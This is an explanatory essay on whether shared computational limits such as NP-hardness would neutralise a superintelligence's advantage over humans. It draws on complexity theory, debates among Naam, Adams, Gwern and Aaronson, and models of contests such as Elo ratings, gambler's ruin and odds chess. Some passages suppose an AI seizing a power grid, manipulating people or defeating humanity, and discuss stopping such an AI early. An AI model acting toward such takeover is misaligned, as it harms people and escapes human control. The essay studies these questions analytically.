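# Whether shared computational limits neutralize the intelligence gap between AI and humans

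## Why would hard problems limit a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms the ablest people at nearly every intellectual task. Many writers on AI risk expect such a system to gain great power over human affairs because it would plan, predict and invent better than anyone else. A smaller group, including several people with careers in computing, doubts that the extra intelligence would help much. They draw on computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. They argue that planning and prediction are full of problems that no computer, however intelligent, can solve at any useful size. The usual reply is that people face the same limits, so the outcome depends on who copes better within them.

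### What makes a problem hard

A delivery driver has a list of stops and wants the shortest route through them. Computer scientists call this the travelling salesman problem, and each particular list of stops is one *instance* of it. The obvious method is to measure every possible route. Ten stops allow about 3.6 million routes, and fifteen allow 1.3 trillion. A computer that measures a billion routes a second finishes the ten-stop instance in four thousandths of a second and the fifteen-stop instance in 22 minutes. It would need 77 years for twenty stops and about 490 million years for twenty-five.

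Growth of this sort, where each extra stop multiplies the work, is loosely called *exponential*. In *polynomial* growth, by contrast, the work rises as a fixed power of the problem's size, n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. Theorists generally call a method efficient if a polynomial bounds its running time and inefficient if the time grows exponentially, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. The rule is *asymptotic*, meaning that it describes how running time grows as problems become very large, and it can mislead at any given size. A method that took 1.00000001ⁿ steps would count as inefficient, but in practice it would beat an "efficient" one that took n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Aaronson says theorists keep the rule because experience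 has so often borne it out.

A faster machine helps little against exponential growth, which is the important point for the argument about AI. If the driver's computer were a million times faster, it could solve a route with nineteen stops instead of fifteen in the same 22 minutes. On a problem whose running time grows as n², the same speedup would handle instances a thousand times larger.

Better methods exist than measuring every order, but nobody has found one that solves every instance in polynomial time, and there is reason to suspect that nobody will. The reason involves NP, a class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly even if it cannot find them quickly. A Sudoku grid, for example, can take an hour to fill in but only seconds to check. Whether the driver has a route shorter than 100 miles is also an NP question, since anyone given a proposed route can add up its legs.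 A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the rest.

The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, and so is the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a long logical formula. A more everyday example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, which Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, gives in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent, so either all of them have fast methods or none does. A problem is *intractable* if it is solvable in principle but its large instances would take more computing than anyone could ever have.

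NP-hardness is a claim about the *worst case*, meaning the hardest instance of a given size. Some instances are easy, such as planning a route through fifteen stops along a single coast road. A method has to handle the hardest lists of stops only if it guarantees the best route for *every* list. Real drivers instead use a *heuristic*, a method that usually works well but carries no guarantee, such as always heading for the nearest stop not yet visited. They then don't know how close their route is to the best one. *many common problems are np hard and why that matters for ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an errand route that takes three hours to drive, where finding out whether a shorter route exists is itself a hard problem.

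### P versus NP in December 2026

The case for intractability rests on the unproven belief that P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and P equals NP if every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The question has been open for 55 years, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

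Whether P ≠ NP is still an open question in December 2026, although AI has recently settled some related ones. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for calculations built from additions and multiplications. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson wrote that his confidence in P ≠ NP had fallen from 97 to 95 percent when the two companies' AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how quickly the time needed to solve such problems must grow, and had risen to 96 percent after the VP ≠ VNP news. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". On 3 December, Fortnow said that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime from people or machines, and compared giving the problem to language models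 to asking cavemen to land on the moon.

The two expect a proof to reach the same conclusion, though they disagree about when it will come. Knowing whether P equals NP would not by itself settle what an AI can do. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to run, and that existing software could still handle the instances people care about even if P does not equal NP.

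### Three versions of the argument

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction novelist, argued against the idea of a "hard takeoff" in two guest posts for Charlie Stross in early 2014. In a hard takeoff, an idea Naam takes from a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a machine smarter than its makers designs a still smarter machine in less time, and the process repeats until humanity is left far behind. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam argues that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. His main example is chemistry. Modeling molecules exactly requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which takes so much computation beyond a few electrons that chemists use approximations instead. Even the fastest and least accurate approximations scale as N². When Naam wrote, computing power per dollar had risen trillions of times since the 1950s, but problems such as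 protein folding were still hard. His essays soon drew replies, including Hertling (2014), *the singularity is still closer than it appears*.

He then supposes, by analogy, that designing a mind is an N² problem too. A team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. The AI can do twice the design work, but if work grows as the square of the intelligence designed, twice the work buys only √2 times the intelligence, a gain of about 40 percent. The new AI surpasses its designer by that smaller ratio, so its own successor improves by the square root of √2, or 19 percent. Multiplied together, the gains come to 2 raised to the power ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, and since that sum approaches 1, the whole process tops out at a doubling of the first AI's intelligence. If the work grew as the cube, the same rule would allow a total gain of only 41 percent. Only where difficulty rises in simple proportion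 to intelligence does each generation double the last one without end. (These are the figures in Naam's updated text. The original post, which Gwern Branwen quotes in the critique discussed below, had the second AI only 70 percent as intelligent as the first.)

In his second essay, Naam goes further and suggests that raising intelligence might be exponentially hard, like the travelling salesman problem. A reader, Paul Baumbart, had charted how an AI's intelligence would grow under various assumptions about difficulty. Growth levelled off in almost every case where difficulty rose faster than in proportion to intelligence. Naam adds that the chart leaves out new hardware arriving over time.

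Naam also offers empirical evidence. He says corporations are already superhuman intelligences working to improve themselves. Intel uses tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. The result was decades of doubling at a roughly constant pace, with no sudden acceleration. Naam does not dispute that people can build digital minds or that their arrival would be a big event, but he denies that the first of them would outstrip the large organisations that produced it.

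In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* (2018), Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, applied the hardness of problems to a different question, the future of human jobs. "Computer" was once a human occupation, and NASA employed people to do calculations by hand. After machines became a billion times better at arithmetic, NASA ended up with more mathematicians and programmers than it had ever had human computers. Myhrvold argues that this happened because mathematics contains many kinds of problem, some provably difficult or impossible for any computer, and each advance in computing opens up new problems that need clever people to make them manageable. He sees intelligence as a similarly vast collection of tasks of very different complexity, and expects AI to take over more of them while a growing range of work remains for humans. His argument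 does not address what a superintelligence could do to its rivals.

Keith Adams, an investor who took part in starting Facebook's AI lab in 2013, makes the most sweeping version of the argument that hard problems would limit a superintelligence. Adams (2026) complains in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that the debate about AI catastrophe depends on a word with no technical definition, so nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" or compute bounds on what it can achieve. Hardness does have a technical definition, and he stresses how general it is. Results in complexity theory hold for any machine that works on the principles of known computers. They classify a problem by every possible method of solving it, including methods no one has thought of yet, so he argues that even a very intelligent machine would be bound by them.

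Adams's examples are finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, satisfying a logical formula, and packing a bag with the most valuable items it can carry. He argues that such problems are everywhere in ordinary life, so they would limit a superintelligence just as they limit people. He adds that people could also use hard problems to contain AI, as cryptographers already use them to stop eavesdroppers. He thinks most people who discuss AI risk concede far too much at the outset. They assume the machine has godlike computing power and then ask whether it could act on the physical world, for instance by seizing a power grid or tricking a student into mixing chemicals. Adams argues that such computing power is itself impossible. He acknowledges that his argument depends on P ≠ NP, but considers the chance that P = NP vanishingly small. He concludes that people who call for halting AI research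 or nationalising the industry should first produce a formal argument as rigorous as complexity theory.

The LessWrong post on common NP-hard problems makes a milder claim. Its examples are finding a meeting time for a dozen busy people, seating wedding guests, and timetabling exams so that no student has two at once. According to the post, heuristics usually find a decent answer to these problems quickly, but the effort can grow exponentially as the standard for "good enough" rises. An AI can compute for longer to get a better result, but only until its owner can't afford to double the computing bill again.

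### The argument as a chain

None of these writers sets out every step between "the problems are hard" and "superintelligence would change little". The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, fills in the gaps, with Naam chiefly in mind, in order to criticise the result. The reconstruction runs roughly as follows:

1. Most of the tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse. Planning routes, proving theorems, training neural networks and playing Go are among the examples.
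2. Anyone can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. So the best agent solves problems only slightly larger than its rivals can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent has only small long-term effects.
7. If each AI has only small effects, all AIs together have small effects.
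8. So the arrival of superintelligent AI changes little.

The driver's example shows why step 3 is plausible, because a computer a million times faster could handle only four more stops. Steps 4 and 5 concern how much benefit a better solution brings in the world. Complexity theory doesn't address that, so a defender of the argument has to support those steps some other way.

Gwern accepts that the argument is valid but disputes its premises. One premise is that most tasks are NP-hard, and Gwern replies that the theorems apply to exact solutions that work for every instance. An agent can often settle for an approximate answer, or take advantage of the instances it meets being easy. It may also be able to change the problem, as a warehouse owner does by painting lines on the floor to guide robots that would otherwise have to find their way by sight.

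*Constant factors* weaken the claim that the best agent gets only slightly further. These are differences in speed that do not depend on problem size, and complexity theory deliberately leaves them out. Two agents can face the same growth curve while one of them runs far better code on specialised chips or buys more hardware. Critics of step 4 point out that a tiny lead can win the whole prize in a contest. Critics of step 5 argue that small gains compound, because an agent can reinvest each gain and start the next from a higher base. The objection to step 7 is that people can copy software onto as many machines as they can afford, so a billion AIs that were individually no cleverer than a person might still transform society.

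Gwern holds that any one of these objections destroys the argument. That is true of the argument as written, because each step depends on the one before it, but a skeptic can still defend a weaker claim. In replies to critical commenters, *Many Common Problems Are NP-Hard and Why That Matters for AI* mostly agrees with Gwern and restates its point, which is that complexity imposes a "soft limit" in some circumstances and that it is worth knowing which ones.

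## Does it help that humans face the same limits?

A system that faces computational limits can be compared with a perfect system or with a rival. Princeton's algorithms course notes, *Intractability*, show how far away perfection can be. If every electron in the universe were a supercomputer, and all of them worked for the lifetime of the universe on a problem that takes N! steps, such as measuring every route through N stops, they would complete about 10¹⁰⁸ steps in total. For 1,000 stops, the problem takes more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

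On this *absolute* reading of the limit, people and machines are in the same position, because neither will ever finish. The *relative* reading compares how far each gets. Sotala uses the relative reading in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* when he asks how much more capable than humans AI could become. The skeptics' theorems are about the absolute limit, but the skeptics draw a relative conclusion from them, that a superintelligence would change little. They need a further argument to connect the two.

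### An argument about Go

In about 2016, a Reddit user called lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, replied to Gwern's essay and only partly agreed with it. They wrote that there is almost certainly no good algorithm for working out who would win from a random position in the board game Go with perfect play, and by how much. An AI that turned the whole galaxy into a quantum computer might still not have the answer before the heat death of the universe. But the AI may only need to beat people at Go every time, and, as they put it, "if the task is hard, humans can't do it either."

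Gwern, replying to lazygraduatestudent, called this a cute reversal that doesn't rule out Naam's position. If AIs can't solve harder problems than humans can, a skeptic can still say that they are all equally powerful.

Gwern is right that, taken alone, "humans can't do it either" leaves AI and humans tied, which is all the skeptic wants. But two players can both fall short of perfect Go while one of them wins every game. Shared limits produce real ties only when a task is so easy that both sides do it perfectly, or so hard that neither can make any progress. Two adults will draw at noughts and crosses, and two people will do equally well at guessing the toss of a fair coin. Most tasks lie between these extremes, where a shared limit doesn't settle who is ahead.

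Gwern points out that even deciding who has won a Go position belongs to a class of problems that may be harder than NP, yet AI greatly surpasses people at the game. Gwern and lazygraduatestudent disagreed less than the thread suggests. When another commenter said that an AI's power would come from being stronger than humans, not from solving impossible problems, lazygraduatestudent agreed: "It will be more powerful than humans; it will not be omnipotent." Lazygraduatestudent was worried about people who picture a superintelligence as a god, when it might be unable, for instance, to predict how the world will respond to its political manoeuvres or to break codes that people had designed.

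A more formal argument that everyone is equally powerful uses the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which the AI researcher François Chollet has cited. By this theorem, no method does better than brute-force search on random instances of an optimization problem. Aaronson calls the theorem trivial and says that using it to find limits on AI is not a promising sign. Random instances have no pattern for a clever method to exploit, whereas someone planning a delivery round can use the way towns cluster and roads join them.

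Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, a survey of the problem, argues that P ≠ NP has no bearing on the differences between humans and machines, because it would limit all ordinary digital computing and plausibly brains as well. To defeat humanity, robots would only need to be smarter than us, with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution. They would not need to solve every NP problem quickly. He adds that a proof of P = NP would not guarantee a robot uprising either. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson expects that robots that overtake us will, like us, still have no general method for automating mathematical discovery.

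Adams could accept all of this. His point that hard problems would limit machines as they limit people is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to be all-powerful, but a weaker one to someone who expects them to be limited yet still more capable than humans.

### What a shared limit does to a gap

Suppose two sides use the same method on the same kind of problem, and one has a thousand times more computing power. If a problem of size n takes n³ steps, the stronger side can handle problems ten times larger, because 10³ is 1,000. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, each extra unit of size doubles the work. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the stronger side can handle problems only about ten units larger.

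Poole's *Understanding Time Complexity* reproduces these figures from a 1979 textbook by Michael Garey and David Johnson. The last column below applies them to a case where the side with less computing power can solve problems up to size 40.

| Cost of size n | Effect of 1,000 times more computing | Poorer side reaches 40, richer side reaches about |
|---|---|---|
| n | n × 1,000 | 40,000 |
| n² | n × 31.6 | 1,265 |
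| n³ | n × 10 | 400 |
| n⁵ | n × 3.98 | 159 |
| 2ⁿ | n + 9.97 | 50 |
| 3ⁿ | n + 6.29 | 46 |

Games behave like the bottom rows of the table. A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. If it follows six continuations at each move on average (its *effective branching factor*), it has to examine about 6ᵈ positions to look d moves ahead. A thousand times more computing lets it look log 1,000 / log 6, or about four, moves further ahead, two for each player.

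So when the computation a problem needs grows exponentially with its size, a huge gap in computing power shrinks to a small gap in the size of problem that can be solved, but never to zero. The gap also shrinks in relative terms as problems get bigger, since a lead of ten is 25 percent at size 40 and 1 percent at size 1,000. In an example from ChalmersGU Data Structure Courses' *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?*, a machine ten times faster moves from size 1,000 to size 1,003.

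These calculations favour the skeptic in one respect, because they assume both sides use the same method. When the number of steps needed grows as bⁿ, a side that can run B steps can handle problems of size log B / log b. More computing raises B, but lowering b with a better method can increase that size far more. A chess position has roughly 35 legal moves. The standard pruning technique skips lines of play that can't affect the choice, and if the program happens to examine the best moves first, this cuts the effective branching factor to about six, the square root of 35. If each program can examine a billion positions, one that follows all 35 moves searches just under six moves ahead, and one that prunes searches between eleven and twelve. The first program would need about 700 million times more computing to search as far ahead as the second.

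P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial method for NP-hard problems but would not set a minimum value for b. There is also some historical evidence that methods matter more than machines. According to *Progress In Algorithms Beats Moore's Law*, a Slashdot post by Relic of the Future, a report to the US president and Congress credited hardware with a speedup of about 1,000 times over fifteen years and better algorithms with a speedup of more than 43,000 times. The algorithm figure is second-hand and shouldn't be generalized to every kind of problem.

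The value of a lead in problem size depends on how the benefit grows with size. In the 2ⁿ row, one side reaches size 40 and the other reaches 50. If the benefit is proportional to size, the stronger side gets 25 percent more. If the benefit doubles with each extra unit of size, the stronger side gets about a thousand times more, which offsets the exponential growth in computation. If a working drug or weapon requires its designers to handle size 45, only the stronger side gets it. If nothing beyond size 30 is useful, the extra computing is wasted. Complexity theorists study how much computation a problem requires, but estimating the benefit of solving it requires knowledge of the particular field.

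The skeptics do have evidence from real fields. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear growth in performance on almost any measure. He relies on *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), in which Neil Thompson and colleagues present case studies of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power in these five areas grew by 38 to 145 percent a year from 1990, and even the lower rate compounds to a factor of about 16,000 over thirty years. Thompson and colleagues attribute at least half of the improvement in these areas to this growth, although each unit of computing had only a tiny effect.

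If that pattern holds, an AI with a thousand times more computing than its rival gets a fixed number of extra points, not a thousand times the score. This is a serious problem for the theories of runaway growth that Thorstad criticizes. It is less of a problem for the claim that AI would have a large lead over people, because a fixed number of points can be a large advantage. In chess and Go ratings, for instance, a fixed gain multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. Thorstad notes that his argument is compatible with AI systems doing research with more intelligence, memory and speed than human researchers. He says that diminishing returns come from the problems rather than the agents working on them, so they would slow both humans and AI.

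Gwern looks for a precedent among animals. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons and a cat 760 million, but cats do not seem eleven times as good at hunting. Humans have 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat. Each added neuron seems to have brought less benefit than the one before, yet humans went to the moon and drove many species to extinction. The comparison is loose, because elephants have three times as many neurons as people, and much of human power comes from hands, language and what earlier generations wrote down. But it still shows that one species can dominate the rest despite diminishing returns to brainpower.

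### Advantages that complexity theory leaves out

Theorists have a good reason to look only at growth. Aaronson explains that the number of steps a program takes varies wildly from one machine to another, while the rate of growth is the part of a problem's difficulty that stays the same when technology changes. In the Preposterous Universe interview *Scott Aaronson on Complexity, Computation, and Quantum Gravity*, he says the field has little interest in learning that a problem of size 1,000 takes 30K of memory and one of size 2,000 takes 50K. But such details can affect which agent wins a contest between two.

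Constant factors are one such detail. Gwern estimates that careful code and specialised chips can speed up computation by several orders of magnitude. On an exponential problem, that speedup allows for a few extra units of size, as the table shows, but it helps much more on the many everyday tasks where the required computation grows more slowly. New kinds of hardware can also change how fast it grows. Naam's example of a hard problem was molecular chemistry, and a quantum computer with a few hundred reliable qubits might simulate some molecules that ordinary computers can't.

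Speed matters in its own right when there is a deadline. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes a week to compute. Even if two sides can solve exactly the same problems, the slower one could lose every time because its answers come too late.

A program can also keep millions of items in working memory at once, whereas most people can repeat only three to seven digits backwards, by Gwern's figures. People can write longer lists down, but looking things up on paper is slow, and it is hard to notice a connection between two facts on different pages.

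AI also has the advantage of being easy to copy. A society has to start with millions of children and train the best of them for fifteen years or more to produce a world-champion Go player, whereas an engineer can duplicate AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, by copying a file. The shared limit does restrict what the copies can do together. If a thousand copies divide up one problem that takes 2ⁿ steps, they increase the n they can handle by only about ten, the same gain as from one machine a thousand times faster. But they can also work on a thousand separate problems at once, and the exponential growth doesn't reduce that thousandfold gain. A company or an army has far more medium-sized problems than giant ones, so this may be the larger advantage.

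### Can a person think anything an AI can?

Some writers also argue for equality from the theory of what computers can work out with unlimited time and memory. Computers above a modest threshold, called *Turing-complete*, can all simulate one another, though perhaps slowly. A person with pencil and paper can follow the instructions of any program, and so can in principle carry out any computation that an AI can.

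David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *David Deutsch* that the brain's only hardware limits are speed and memory, and that people could extend both with whatever technology an AI uses. He granted that many travelling salesman problems would still take longer than the age of the universe to solve. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, he rejects the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch writes that computers can remove obstacles of speed or memory, as pencil and paper have done for centuries, and that supposing any other obstacle is an appeal to the supernatural.

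Aaronson once held a similar view. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he doubted that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs, because there is a ceiling on what kinds of computation are possible. A mind ten thousand times faster than ours would be impressive, but we could still follow its history in extreme slow motion. On Reddit, lazygraduatestudent suggested, also by analogy with Turing-completeness, that people might understand any AI if it were slowed down by a factor of, say, a million.

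If an AI thinks ten thousand times faster than a person, the person needs 27 years to follow one day of its thinking. If it thinks a million times faster, following one hour takes 114 years. At these speeds, anyone who has to respond to the AI's plans will be far too late.

The memory requirement is just as much of a problem. Gwern told lazygraduatestudent that a human with 80 billion neurons cannot exactly simulate an AI with 160 billion, and lazygraduatestudent replied that pencil and paper would make up the difference. In the essay, Gwern imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to fill them. The ant might eventually work out what humans are doing, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, not in the ant. A commenter on *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* makes the same point about his childhood, saying that in kindergarten he could have learned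 to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic but would have had no idea why he was doing it.

Mathematics offers some evidence on the other side. lazygraduatestudent believes that a decent student can understand any known proof with enough work, even a proof by a genius. Gwern replied that plenty of students drop out. Even if the claim is true, it only covers proofs that somebody has already found. Finding a proof can be far harder than following it, just as solving a Sudoku can be far harder than checking the solution. In a contest, the side that finds the answer first usually has the advantage.

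A skeptic also can't comfortably combine the universality argument with the argument from intractability. Intractable problems are solvable in principle, but we lack the time and memory to solve them. Someone who thinks that an exponential running time defeats a superintelligence can't then dismiss it as a detail if humans think a million times more slowly. Aaronson's essay for philosophers has as a central theme that efficiency still matters after we know that something is computable.

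Aaronson has since described the gap in terms of understanding and insight rather than mere memory and calculation speed. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, his debate with the psychologist, he defines a superintelligence as something that surpasses the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann surpassed an average person. He sees no reason to think that brains are near the physical limit, since the width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply restricted their size, and they did not evolve to do algebraic number theory. He says that whether such a mind can exist is an open question about technology and biology, which mathematics can't settle.

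### What the reply still needs

The reply that humans face the same limits therefore removes one argument that AI would gain little, but it doesn't show that AI would gain much. Showing that requires at least one of two further premises.

If the computation required grows exponentially with problem size, the stronger side may be able to solve only slightly larger problems. Its advantage then matters only if a small lead brings a large benefit, as it does when the winner takes the whole prize.

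The alternative is that the stronger side can bypass the hard problem. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory sets no practical bound on AI or humans, for much the same reasons that Gwern gives against the first step of the skeptics' argument. A commenter objects that approximations introduce errors, which accumulate over a long plan, and that nobody can compute how other people will react to the plan. On Reddit, lazygraduatestudent also doubted that hard problems can always be circumvented, and listed scheduling airline flights, searching for proofs and finding software bugs as hard problems that come up naturally. They still expected AI to dominate humans, so their version of the reply rests mainly on the value of a lead, whereas Gwern relies on both premises.

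The skeptic is right in cases where both premises fail. Seating guests at a wedding may be one. The couple can't avoid seating their guests, and a plan slightly closer to the best possible one would hardly change the evening.

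## How does a small edge in skill become a win?

In contests, a small edge often brings a large reward, whereas the skeptics' argument relies partly on the claim that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards. Gwern points out that a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company whose profit is a few percent of its revenue would gain a major advantage over its rivals by removing the last 1–2 percent of waste from its planning. Repetition can also turn a small advantage into a large one, even when no single round matters much.

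### What happens over many rounds

Suppose player A beats player B in 51 percent of rounds, there are no draws, and whoever wins more rounds wins the match. A's lead, counted as rounds won minus rounds lost, grows by 0.02 per round on average. Luck typically moves the actual lead above or below its expected value by about the square root of the number of rounds. The expected lead grows faster than the effect of luck and eventually outweighs it.

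| Rounds | A's expected lead | Typical effect of luck | A's chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 51% |
| 101 | 2 | 10 | 58% |
| 1,001 | 20 | 32 | 74% |
| 10,001 | 200 | 100 | 98% |

Halving A's edge roughly quadruples the number of rounds A needs for a 95 percent chance of winning the match. A needs about 6,800 rounds with a 51 percent chance of winning each round, 270 with a 55 percent chance and 65 with a 60 percent chance.

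Even a single game can contain many rounds. Suppose that a chess game continues until one player makes a losing blunder, and that A blunders on 1 percent of moves and B on 2 percent. With that one-point difference, B blunders first in about two-thirds of games, and A wins about 86 percent of nine-game matches. Gwern gives the real example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, whose ranking changed with small improvements in its neural network's next-move predictions.

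These figures depend on the rounds being roughly independent. If A's results share a cause, such as a flawed plan that A follows in every round, adding rounds helps much less. With a correlation of only 0.01 between any two rounds, 10,001 rounds are equivalent to about 99 independent ones, and A's chance of winning the match falls from 98 percent to 58 percent.

Luck within each round also slows the process down. If luck alone decides 98 percent of rounds and A wins all the others, A still wins 51 percent overall, but the difference takes thousands of rounds to show. Poker players can play that many hands, but two countries on the brink of war can't repeat the crisis thousands of times.

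A small edge becomes a reliable win when a contest consists of many roughly independent decisions and luck doesn't outweigh their combined effect. It must also be possible to play better than people do, and the rival must be unable to quit before the edge adds up.

### Ratings and draws

Chess players measure strength with *Elo ratings*. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

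E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent.

Gwern applies the formula to Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating of 2882 is the highest any person has reached, and Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016 with a rating of 3358. The 476-point difference gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent. Gwern concludes that it would win about 94 percent of games and 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

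This treats the expected score as the chance of winning, which ignores draws, and top players draw often. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) reports that after nine games of the 2026 world championship match, the challenger Javokhir Sindarov led Gukesh Dommaraju by two points, with two wins and seven draws. He had scored 61 percent of the points but won only 22 percent of the games.

Komodo's 94 percent could mean 94 wins and six losses in a hundred games, or 88 wins and twelve draws. In the second case, Komodo would fail to win a five-game match only if all five games were draws, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. Gwern's shortcut may overstate how often Komodo would win a game and understate how often it would win a match. Draws make an upset less likely here because the weaker player has to win games.

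Engines have improved since 2016. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* reports that the best now have ratings above 3600. A rating that high would give an engine an expected score of about 98 percent against Carlsen at his peak. That figure is rough, because engines get their ratings mainly by playing one another and rarely play people on equal terms.

### Games with a ceiling

Extra skill gives no advantage once both sides play perfectly. Checkers (draughts) is the best example beyond children's games. In 1992 the champion Marion Tinsley beat Chinook, a program built by Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta. Tinsley had to withdraw from a rematch in 1994, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* (2007). Schaeffer's group later proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and the proof kept dozens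 of computers running almost continuously from 1989, according to *Checkers Is Solved* (2007).

In Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, Schaeffer says that nobody alive can win a game against the full program, although a person who played perfectly could draw. Even a far more intelligent machine could only draw against that person. But a stronger player can still beat anyone who makes mistakes.

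Nobody has solved chess, so it is harder to measure how far human play is from perfect. One way to get a rough idea is to give the human extra pieces against a computer, which also tests how far skill can make up for having fewer resources.

### Starting with less

A simple betting game shows what a shortage of resources does. Two players have N units of money between them and bet one unit at a time until one of them has everything. Player A starts with i units and wins each bet with probability p. If r = (1 − p)/p, then A's chance of ending up with all the money is

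(1 − rⁱ) / (1 − rᴺ).

When p is one half, A's chance is i/N, A's share of the money at the start. Mathematicians call this problem *gambler's ruin*. The table gives A's chances when the players have 100 units between them.

| A's chance of winning each bet | A starts with 50 | A starts with 10 | A starts with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 51% | 88% | 34% | 4% |
| 55% | over 99.9% | 87% | 18% |
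| 60% | over 99.9% | 98% | 33% |

If A has a 51 percent chance of winning each bet and both players start with the same amount, A wins everything 88 percent of the time. If A starts with only 10 of the 100 units, the same edge more than triples A's chance of winning compared with a fair game, but A still goes broke about two times in three. A short run of bad luck can end the game before the small edge adds up over many bets.

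A somewhat larger edge makes up for the poor start. With 10 units, A needs to win only about 51.7 percent of bets to have an even chance of taking everything, though with a single unit it needs to win two-thirds for the same chance. The table gives some support to the hope of stopping a dangerous AI early, while it controls very little, but the protection weakens quickly as the AI's edge or resources grow.

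The size of the bets matters too. If the players start with equal amounts but bet ten units at a time, A's chance of winning falls from 88 percent to 55 percent. If they bet everything at once, it falls to 51 percent. The weaker player should therefore try to settle the contest in a few large gambles, and the stronger player should avoid them.

The formula also assumes that both players keep betting until one is broke. From an equal start at 51 percent, that takes about 1,900 bets on average. After a hundred bets, B has lost only two units on average and could leave with most of its starting money. An investor who keeps losing to a cleverer trader can stop trading. A country under attack usually can't make the attacks stop, so its losses to an enemy with a small edge can keep growing.

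### Chess with missing pieces

In *odds chess*, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The pseudonymous blogger titotal used odds chess in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* to question the idea that a much more intelligent AI would obviously defeat humanity. Under the Elo formula, titotal's rating of about 1100 gave them roughly one chance in 1.3 million of beating the engine Stockfish 14 in a normal game.

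When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding large mistakes and trading pieces at every opportunity. titotal began with 39 points of pieces against Stockfish's 30, by the usual point values. Trading off all the knights and bishops would make that 27 against 18, a proportionally larger lead, and leave the engine with fewer pieces to set traps. titotal won two games out of four against Stockfish without two bishops, but took about 50 games to get a first win against Stockfish without a rook.

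titotal concludes that some shortages of resources are too large for any level of intelligence to overcome. That must be true in chess, since a lone king can't win. But Stockfish is a poor test of where the limit lies. It normally chooses moves as if its opponent were as strong as itself, so it doesn't look for moves that would confuse a weaker player.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that several people, working independently of the main project, have adapted into bots that specialise in playing with missing pieces. *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) links an early match of this kind, against the Czech grandmaster David Navara, to a feature called "contempt", which lets Leela allow for a difference in strength between the players. The bots' developers also trained neural networks for particular handicaps. A decade ago, the best engine and a typical grandmaster were about even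 in blitz, or very fast chess, when the engine started without a knight. The table shows some later results.

| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5 out of 8 |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8.5 out of 9 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | knight | blitz | 14 out of 16 |
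| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 out of 14 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 out of 31 |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 out of 34 |

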